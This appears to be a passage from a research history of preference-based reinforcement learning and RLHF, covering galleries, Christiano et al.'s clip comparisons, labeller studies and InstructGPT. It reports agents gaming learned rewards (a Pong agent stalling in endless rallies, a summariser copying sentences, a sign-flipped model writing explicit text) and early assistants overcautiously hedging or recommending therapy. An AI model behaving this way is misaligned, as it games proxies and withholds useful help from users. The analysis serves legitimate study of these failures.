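A program that always showed the image with the highest predicted value would choose the first candidate, and one that always showed the image with the most uncertain prediction would choose the third. Expected improvement is highest for the second, which is predicted to be slightly worse than the current best but has a fair chance of being much better.

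Five people tested the gallery by looking for a target image among 38 materials. One image in each pair was always the predicted best, and the gallery alternated among three methods of choosing the other. Over 50 trials each, people needed an average of 8.6 clicks when the gallery used expected improvement, 17.9 when it chose the most uncertain image, and 18.4 when it chose images at random from across the range. The CueFlik team reported a similarly disappointing result for active learning a year later, when the images it chose did not improve users' rules. Brochu and colleagues, who were testing the algorithm, acknowledged that looking for a picture already on the screen would be an unrealistic task for an HCI evaluation.

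The researchers learned more about users when they moved on to animated smoke, which had 12 settings to adjust. *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) reports that people who had spent a little time with the system began to understand some of the settings and wanted to fix their values by hand. They also found choosing from pairs inefficient. The new gallery showed four animations at once, let users restrict any setting, and used earlier sessions to learn which kinds of smoke people tended to want.

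The researchers compared three ways of asking the user in a simpler task with four settings and a target animation. They measured error as the distance between the settings the user accepted and the target's settings.

| Form of question | Average rounds | Animations viewed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one animation from 0 to 1 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |
| Choose between two | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
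| Give preferences among four | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |

Choosing from pairs saved a great deal of time but did not bring people closer to the target than rating did. The errors varied so much from session to session that the small difference between the two methods means little. Some users said pairs were difficult because they gave so little feedback. Brochu and colleagues had argued against ratings because a person's scale drifts over time and early examples anchor it. Their results support comparisons mainly as a way to ask people for fewer judgements.

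Novices who had to adjust all 12 settings by hand became so frustrated that the researchers stopped the trial. With the full gallery, users settled on an animation in about five rounds. In a last experiment, people looked for smoke they had only imagined. They took an average of 6.5 rounds when the gallery had learned from earlier sessions and 11.25 when it had not. But the faster sessions all came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers had also noticed that users started to quit after about 20 rounds if they saw no progress, which is close to Takagi's limit.

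### Search engines, patients and robots

Comparisons were also spreading in machine learning. In 2009 Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims published *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which one did better. A search engine can make this comparison by mixing the results of two ranking methods into one list and recording which method's results people click.

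A dueling-bandit algorithm is designed to keep its regret low, which means comparing poor options as rarely as possible. An animator using a gallery expects to see some bad smoke animations before finding a good one, but a person searching for a pharmacy wants a useful list immediately and probably doesn't know that they are giving feedback.

Unlike galleries and bandits, preference-based RL deals with an agent whose early actions affect what it can do later. In a 2012 paper, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues used the example of simulated cancer treatment. To set a numerical reward, a designer has to decide how many units of tumour growth a patient's death is worth, whereas a doctor only has to say which of two outcomes is better.

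Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an agent present whole runs of behaviour for a person to compare. Their agents were simple, with at most four degrees of freedom, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues asked for comparisons of shorter segments. In their experiments, a statistical model supplied the answers instead of people, so the results could not show how well the method handled real people's mistakes. Wilson's co-author Alan Fern had also worked on the model of assistance that the Berkeley group cited.

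### Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues wanted to use comparisons on much harder problems, where the agent sees raw images or controls dozens of joints. Their system runs three processes at once, and none has to wait for the others. In the first, the agent acts and learns from the predicted rewards. The second sends pairs of clips to a person to compare, and the third fits the reward model to the answers so far.

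The Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds and the robot clips 1.5 seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Their instructions told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and explained what counted as better for each task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, standing upright came first, and speed to the right was only a tie-breaker. The contractors were therefore judging how well the clips met the researchers' goal, and their own tastes had little influence.

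To choose which pairs to send to contractors, the system trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the ones on which the three models disagreed most. For example, if the models gave the first clip of a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, that pair would probably be sent. The researchers called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. They thought it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as Akrour and colleagues had done in 2012.

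The 2007 gallery work had already given a reason for caution about asking people about whatever a model is most uncertain about. Such questions are easier to justify for a reward model, though, because it has to score everything the agent tries, including poor behavior, whereas the gallery only has to help find one good surface.

The main experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had a numerical reward. The researchers hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure success. They blacked out the score on the screen and stopped telling the agent when an episode had ended, because either could have revealed the goal. Continuous episodes also meant the agent couldn't gain by choosing when to finish. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so the researchers set its average to zero.

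On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. As a benchmark, the researchers also used a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with more true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as a simulated one. On Ant, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained on simulated ones, apparently because people preferred clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward makes learning easier because it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success.

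The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or approach training on the true score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved substantially but never matched those trained on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so the true score gives it little to learn from. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing.

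Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the simulated and true-reward results are averages over three or five runs. One of the researchers also gave the feedback for two of the eight robotics tasks. The general pattern is clear enough, but small differences between the results with human and simulated answers could easily be due to chance.

The most impressive demonstrations had no existing reward to compare with. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves, so the evidence that non-experts can teach with this method comes only from the standard tasks.

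The researchers estimated that 5,000 human answers took about five hours and would cost only $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

### When the questions stop too early

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting every comparison at the start, before the agent had learned anything. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same long rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips. As the agent improved, it reached situations that those clips had not covered, and maximising the incomplete reward led to unintended behaviour.

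The simulated labeller used in this test never made a mistake, but even correct answers give poor guidance if they don't cover the situations the agent will meet. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. In the Atari experiments, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that it would give enough weight to the agent's current behaviour. Dropping older answers would also gradually remove a labeller's outdated standards, though that was not the researchers' reason for doing it.

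Users of Crayons had worked in a similar cycle, but they could see a mistake and decide what to correct. The contractors saw only the pairs of clips that the system selected, so they couldn't report that the Pong agent had stopped trying to score unless a pair happened to show the difference.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a related weakness. If the agent keeps doing much the same thing, its clips look alike, and the person can't convey much by choosing between them. The researchers therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations, which let a person show the agent something it has not yet tried.

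The 2017 paper gives two kinds of evidence for asking people to compare clips rather than score them. The researchers say that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, but they report no experiment on this. They did test the two formats using simulated answers. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varies widely, and neither format was consistently better on Atari. This result is useful for understanding how to train reward models, but it doesn't measure how well people answer either kind of question.

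The researchers did study how long people took. With very short clips, contractors spent most of their time working out what was going on, while with longer clips the time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, so that contractors would waste less time working out the situation.

### What the 2017 paper took from earlier work

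Four of the paper's 45 references come from interactive evolution and preference galleries: a 2006 design system by Machwe and Parmee, the CHI paper on Picbreeder, the 2010 animation gallery, and a 2016 project by Sørensen and colleagues in which people bred players for *Super Mario*. Christiano and colleagues cite all four in a single clause and use none of their methods or findings.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says more about agents that people teach directly. Its citations for TAMER include Knox and Stone's 2013 paper from an HCI conference. It mentions COACH and the prosthetic arm mainly to explain why it takes a different approach, since those agents learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which would be impractical for Atari. It also describes its method as a special case of the Berkeley group's cooperative game, with the person limited to stating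 preferences.

They drew mainly on machine learning and statistics. Besides borrowing from Wilson and colleagues and from Bradley and Terry, they followed Akrour and colleagues in their basic approach and a 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues in selecting questions by uncertainty. Their references leave out Takagi's survey, Baluja's neural networks, dueling bandits, Crayons and CueFlik.

Even if the findings about people stayed in HCI, the algorithm probably did not cross from HCI into RL, because the preference gallery was itself a product of machine learning. The 2007 paper appeared at NIPS and adapted a statistical model that two other machine learning researchers had published in 2005. When the animation gallery was accepted three years later, Brochu (2010) joked on a blog about what "a Machine Learning person" was doing at a computer animation conference. Galleries and preference-based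 RL are better understood as separate developments from the same statistical foundation.

The second half is better supported, although the team made some discoveries of their own about the people answering, including their work on clip length and the five minutes of play before labelling. Their view that people compare more consistently than they score was *found again*, since Brochu and colleagues had argued for it in 2007. The idea of training on a model of the person's judgements was also *found again* in relation to interactive evolution, since the team credited TAMER and preference-based RL instead. Learning a reward from comparisons was *inherited* from preference-based RL, which the team clearly acknowledged.

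The work on fatigue was neglected. The limit of 10 or 20 generations did not carry over in that form, because contractors are paid to continue and an agent can go on learning between their answers. But a bored contractor may keep entering answers when a bored animator would quit. The 2017 algorithm assumed that every contractor answered at random 10% of the time, however long they had been working. The researchers suggested that human answers sometimes did worse than simulated ones because of labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors, but they did not report checking whether a person's answers got worse over a session. They could have checked this by repeating 50 early comparisons at the end, which would have taken each contractor about three minutes.

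## How the form of a question changes the answer

The 2017 algorithm assumed that contractors made mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of what the system asked or how. Active learning had started from the even simpler oracle assumption. In 2010, two studies of real teachers showed that a stream of questions changes how people teach, and that the accuracy of their answers depends on what they see with each question. RLHF researchers have since found that wording also affects answers, and some propose choosing wording that makes people's answers fit the algorithm.

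### A robot that kept asking

Active learning can save many labels. Suppose a program has 1,000 photographs sorted by brightness and has to learn where a person draws the line between "dark" and "light". If it always asks about the middle photograph of those still in doubt, each answer rules out half of the remaining places for the line, so ten questions are enough to find it exactly. A program that picked photographs at random would usually need hundreds. But the last few questions all concern photographs close to the line, which are the hardest to judge, and in this simple version a single wrong answer permanently rules out the line's true position.

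According to Amershi and colleagues, active learning has worked well for tasks such as text classification, where people are often paid to label examples over a long period. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz tested it in 2010 with people teaching a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but people found its constant questions annoying and the interaction unbalanced. They also had a poorer understanding of how the robot was learning. Some said the questions made them "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching". A year later, Guillory and Bilmes reported similar findings for a program that recommended films.

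Annoyance mainly affects how long people will keep teaching. Losing track of what the robot has learned can harm the teaching itself, because the person then can't correct a mistake unless the robot asks about it.

Cakmak and Thomaz then had the robot ask only occasionally. In one version, the program decided when to ask, based on how good the person's own examples were and how likely the person was to come up with a useful one by chance. In the other, the robot asked only after the person had said "do you have any questions?" Both versions learned as fast as the robot that asked all the time, and people preferred them to that robot and to one that never asked. They liked the version that waited for permission best, because it left them in full control. The robot could wait for an invitation because its teacher was already paying attention to it, whereas Horvitz had to estimate when a user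 would welcome an offer from LookOut.

### What to show with the question

Rosenthal and Dey, also in 2010, tried to prevent labelling mistakes by giving people more information. Along with each question, their program could show some context for the item, an explanation of that context, a predicted label, and the uncertainty of that prediction. In one study, people sorted strangers' emails into categories and judged whether strangers could be interrupted. In the other, they labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. In both studies, people were most accurate when they saw enough context and the predicted label, but not the uncertainty.

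Context helps someone who is sorting a stranger's email. The benefit of showing the program's guess is harder to interpret. Suppose the program is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 70%. If the person accepts every guess, the labels become more accurate, but the program learns nothing from them because it would have given the same labels itself. People in the studies may not have done this, but a rise in accuracy alone can't rule it out.

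### The noisily rational chooser

In place of the oracle, RLHF usually assumes a person who tends to choose the better option and does so more reliably when the difference is large. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption about pairs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended it to almost anything a person might do around a robot. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options, and they translate each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is

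Pr(*c*) = e^(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ e^(β*r*(*c*′)),

where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for, and the sum covers all the options. β measures how reliable the person is. If two options differ in reward by 1, a person with a β of 0 picks the better one 50% of the time, a person with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with a β of 5 picks it 99% of the time.

| What the person does | Options | What the options stand for |
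|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in each clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have shown | Those paths |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | The paths that fit each instruction |

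For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues relied on COACH's experiment with the virtual dog. The other instructions a person could have given can also help explain what they left unsaid. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, which suggests that the person wants it to move while avoiding the water.

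The method is risky when the robot has to guess which options the person had. Suppose a robot crossing a carpet assigns equal probability to its owner minding (carrying on is worth −2) and approving (+2). Stopping is worth 0 and β is 1. If the owner switches it off, the probability that the owner minds should rise to 88%. If the owner does nothing, the probability that the owner approves should rise to 88%, but only to 63% if the owner is looking at the robot just half the time. Cobot had the same difficulty interpreting its users' silence. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

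The same formula lets a robot choose which kind of question to ask next. In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations were more informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The simulations involved no people and ignored any difference in effort between giving a demonstration and making a comparison, though Jeon and colleagues note that a designer could add a penalty for the person's time.

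The noisily rational model is more realistic than the oracle because it allows for mistakes. But for a given β and pair of clips, the formula assigns the same probability to each answer however the question is worded, and whether the comparison is the labeller's first or five-hundredth.

### Reward and regret

The model also needs an assumption about what people are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward earned during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also care about where the clip leaves the agent.

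Suppose an agent on a grid starts five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time, but most people would surely choose the first.

Regret measures how much worse the agent did than it could have done:

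regret = value of the start − (reward earned + value of the end),

where the value of a position is the best total the agent can still earn from there.

| Clip | Value of the start | Reward earned | Value of the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Putting the difference in regret into the usual formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−4), so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time. The regret model is close to COACH's account of feedback, except that it compares an action with the best the agent could do rather than with what the agent usually does.

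Regret also helps determine the general level of a reward, which comparing the total rewards of equally long clips can't do. If every step earned +1 instead of −1, both clips would earn 2 and the total-reward model would still predict 50%, although the agent's best behaviour would now be never to arrive. Under the regret model, stepping away would no longer count as a mistake. The model therefore predicts different answers for the two rewards, and people's choices can distinguish them. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best behaviour, and that comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't.

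They then tested which model better fitted people's real answers. Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, learned a game in which a delivery van earns money for reaching its destination and loses it for hitting a sheep, and then made a total of 1,812 comparisons of short clips. The average loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the total-reward model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%.

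The regret model is therefore better, but it still predicts people poorly. One reason may be that it assumes people can recognise the best decision, and the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to see. When they trained agents on answers to fewer than about 100 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's results. Without that batch, the total-reward model did worse than driving at random.

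### Fitting the person to the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to fit the model, instead of looking for a model that fit the answers better. They used the delivery game again and taught everyone its scoring rules before asking for comparisons.

In the first study, some participants saw the total reward of each clip and others saw its regret. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but in both groups, answers moved towards the preference model based on the number shown. A real system could not show these numbers, because it would need to know the reward that it was trying to learn.

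In the second study, participants learned to calculate either total reward or regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of clips. The third study changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The wording meant to favour total reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to favour regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

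| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers closer to total reward? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on one game, tested them on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The third row shows a follow-up in which people trained on the delivery van and then judged a spaceship game with different rules. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already answered largely according to regret. Untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on total reward fitted the total-reward model.

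In another follow-up, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would take the van's good or bad luck into account. But the answers moved significantly towards regret, which does not account for luck. So wording can change people's answers in a way the designer didn't intend.

Most groups in these studies had only nine or ten people, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the effects. They are stronger evidence that a seemingly neutral question can influence the answer, since the third study changed just a few words.

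### Better measurement or bending the person?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people turn their preferences into answers, not the preferences themselves. This defence has merit, because "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous when luck is involved. Suppose one clip shows somebody buying a lottery ticket and winning, and another shows somebody keeping their money. One labeller might choose the first for its better outcome and another might choose the second for the better decision, even though they agree about lotteries. Their labels would train the reward model as if they disagreed. Telling people which question to answer removes that confusion, as a careful survey question would. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work arguing that RLHF judgements are better understood as survey measurements than as direct observations of stable preferences.

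But training can also teach people to ignore something important. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the total reward, so a labeller who had learned to judge by total reward would choose the car that is about to crash. That answer would fit the model perfectly but would not help anyone who wanted a safe car.

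In the training study, people trained on total reward followed that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers produced good driving less often than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that total reward leaves out, which is the problem with the general level of the reward. Training on regret improved the driving, and so did both reworded questions.

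A closer fit is therefore not enough to show that a new question is a better measurement. The researchers could check the driving against scoring rules they had written, but a company that trains a chatbot has no such rules. It could ask a separate group with no special training to judge the finished system on whole tasks, and keep the new wording only if that group prefers the result. It would also have to consider what labellers think their answers are for. Studies by Treiman and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, found that people who believe they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have. Ho and colleagues had seen much the same when people used rewards as messages.

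### Comparing groups instead of pairs

Other researchers have changed what the person can see and do. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows all of a simulated robot's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user picks two groups, watches the clips side by side, moves any that are in the wrong group, and says which group is better. Coloured lines mark past comparisons, and grey lines suggest new ones where the reward models disagree. The user can also look for mistakes, which the contractors in 2017 could not do.

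If a user prefers a group of six clips to a group of four, the tool turns that one decision into six pairwise preferences, enough to include every clip at least once. When the researchers recorded all 24 possible pairs instead, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. InstructGPT's engineers had met a related problem, since 36 comparisons from one ranking contain much less information than 36 separate judgements. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, notes that they trained on all the comparisons from one prompt together, because these were so closely related that the reward model could otherwise overfit them.

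Kompatscher and colleagues report that, with simulated users on six tasks, their method increased the robots' final reward by 69.34% over ordinary pairwise comparison. They rescaled the rewards to average them across tasks, and the percentage appears to be a difference on that scale, not a ratio, since they give 41.3% for groups chosen by active learning alone and 28.04% for the gap between the two methods, which is exactly 69.34 minus 41.3. The simulated user also chose which groups to compare by looking at their true rewards, which a real person could not see. This is a stronger form of the oracle assumption, because the simulated user knows which questions are worth asking as well as the answers.

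The interactive method also collected more preferences, about 690 on average compared with 400. When the researchers gave every method the same number, the interactive method still did better than pairwise comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Groups chosen by active learning alone did significantly worse than pairs. Most of the advantage of groups may therefore come from the extra preferences, though choosing the groups well also matters.

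Ten researchers and practitioners with at least a year's experience of RL also tried the tool. They taught a one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes with each method. With the new tool they gave 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% with pairwise comparison. Their robots earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648, but with ten people this difference was not statistically significant either. Participants found the tool more efficient and more useful but harder to use, and the one who trained the best robot called pairwise comparison "less cognitively demanding".

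In its announcement *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence says the research "improves a popular method for fine-tuning AI models by 60%". It mentions the limited number of test subjects but not the lack of statistical significance. The evidence supports the more modest claim that experts can give more preferences in the same time with no apparent loss of accuracy.

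The tool's display is nearly the reverse of what Rosenthal and Dey recommended. It shows where the reward models are uncertain but hides the rewards they predict, to avoid influencing the user. Both choices make sense. An email has a correct category, and a good guess can help someone find it. But when researchers want to learn what a person prefers, showing them a prediction could change that preference.

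### Does this work for language models?

These gains all come from experiments with grids and simulated robots, and there are reasons to doubt that they would transfer directly to training frontier language models. Kompatscher and colleagues say that their tool works best with fewer than 200 behaviours at a time and would probably not scale to the range of outputs a language model can produce. People can also watch several short clips of a hopping robot at once, but they have to read eight long answers one after another.

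The difference between total reward and regret mostly disappears for chatbots. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, the starting value cancels, as it did for COACH's moving standard, and no further reward follows either answer. The choice of model would matter again if people compared unfinished parts of a long task, such as the first ten steps of two agents repairing the same program. One agent might have found the cause of the fault without changing anything yet, while the other had made a quick fix that would create problems later.

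Shi reviews six interfaces, including the clip comparisons of 2017, the ranking screen for InstructGPT and the group comparison tool, and argues that alignment researchers too often treat the interface as an implementation detail. The most relevant to chatbots is DxHF, which Shi and colleagues built in 2025. It uses a second language model to break two answers into separate factual claims, fades the less relevant ones, and draws lines between corresponding claims. A labeller can then see, for example, that both answers give the same date but only one gives a reason. Shi gives no figures for how much this helps. The second model could also introduce errors, such as leaving out the one false claim, though labellers can switch back to the full text.

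In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified the kinds of feedback along nine dimensions, with seven measures of quality. They call pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". The owner of a household robot, for example, might want to show it where the plates go, or comment on something it has just done. Metz and colleagues extend the account by Jeon and colleagues by treating each piece of feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the agent, the interface and the person, including how exhausted the person is. A classification like this can suggest what to test, but it can't show that richer feedback would train a better model.

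The annoyance that Cakmak and colleagues found did not carry over in its original form to paid labelling, because labellers are there to answer questions. Their finding that people lose track of what they are teaching is still relevant. The basic RLHF procedure did not address this problem, since it shows labellers nothing of what the model has learned.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues again found support for Rosenthal and Dey's broader lesson, that what people see with a question affects how they answer it. Their discussion of related work covers preference learning and survey design but mentions neither of the 2010 studies. Knox must have known about both, since he co-wrote the 2014 article that describes them. That article urges designers to adapt learning systems to their users, whereas eleven years later Knox and his colleagues tested how far they could adapt users to the system.

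## Paid labellers and product users: InstructGPT and GPT-4o

Crayons users could decide for themselves what counted as skin. When OpenAI's researchers began applying RLHF to language, they hired labellers to judge the text by written instructions. They had to decide how to choose, pay and check these labellers, questions that crowdsourcing researchers had studied for years. The ratings used for the 2025 GPT-4o update came instead from the product's users.

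### What happened when labellers checked for copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Scale AI supplied the labellers, who picked the best of four texts using a few lines of instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labelled. Scale mixed in test questions on which its most trusted labellers had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

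After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote story continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's more than 85% of the time. After training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, it wrote summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and labellers preferred summaries made by simply copying the first three sentences of the text.

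The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Since a copied sentence is usually true, labellers had some reason to prefer it. The researchers found 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copying to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because it is quick. They failed to catch this in time, partly because the system retrained the reward model as labels arrived, so some of a poor worker's answers could already have been used in training by the time Scale identified that worker.

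In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and training continued while the researchers were asleep. They had instructed labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop the assembly line.

### Training the labellers

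Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), defined a good summary as one the researchers themselves would judge good. They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons on their own.

The labellers came from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. During paid training, they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. They answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, held occasional video calls about disagreements, and paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss.

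This took thousands of hours of labelling, but it worked. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also watched for "labeler drift", a gradual change in the standards that labellers apply. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, and the share of comparisons each source won stayed about the same. This monitoring is a partial exception to the neglect of concept evolution in RLHF. It could detect a change in the whole team's preference between those two sources, but it would miss individual changes that cancelled out. Such checks are now common advice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)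 recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for the same problem.

### Judging for strangers

InstructGPT's contractors judged answers on behalf of customers they never met. To choose them, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and replying to delicate requests. They also asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge for. Candidates generally needed to agree with the researchers about 75% of the time. At first the contractors also marked answers as potentially harmful, but the researchers stopped asking for this because it required too much guessing about how customers would use the text.

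The researchers suspected that the model hedged on easy questions partly because they had asked contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. For example, its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Contractors also put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

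Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built on, 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. A second group, who had supplied no training data but came from the same companies, had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the roughly 40 people who trained it. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to these labellers' preferences and also to their own, because they had written the labellers' instructions.

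### Letting workers ask the questions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) put the judge closer to the position of a user. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork chat with a model about any text task they liked and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers noticed that about 20 people had produced some 80% of the early data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

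The instructions warned that the model made up websites and statistics, but workers still often preferred replies with dead links, even though they could have checked the links by clicking on them.

The task design caused a second problem. To collect data on harm, the researchers asked workers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful reply. The conversations therefore got steadily worse, and the data rarely included a thoughtful answer to a harmful request after the first turn. Early versions learned to be cautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

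For about five weeks, the team collected new comparisons from improved models and retrained roughly once a week. Workers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

The four projects' agreement rates are hard to compare directly. Two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when there are four options and 50% when there are two. A simple correction is

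corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Project | People compared | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
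| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two labellers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researcher and worker | 63% | 0.26 |

The first figure comes from the appendix of the 2019 paper. The paper's main text instead gives 46%, which the appendix lists as the agreement between two labellers.

By this measure, Anthropic's workers were closer to the labellers who rewarded copying in 2019 than to the ones OpenAI trained a year later, yet the assistant improved a great deal. A reward model can find a consistent pattern in tens of thousands of noisy choices as long as the mistakes don't favour the same thing, but in 2019 many of them favoured copying.

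### What crowdsourcing research already knew

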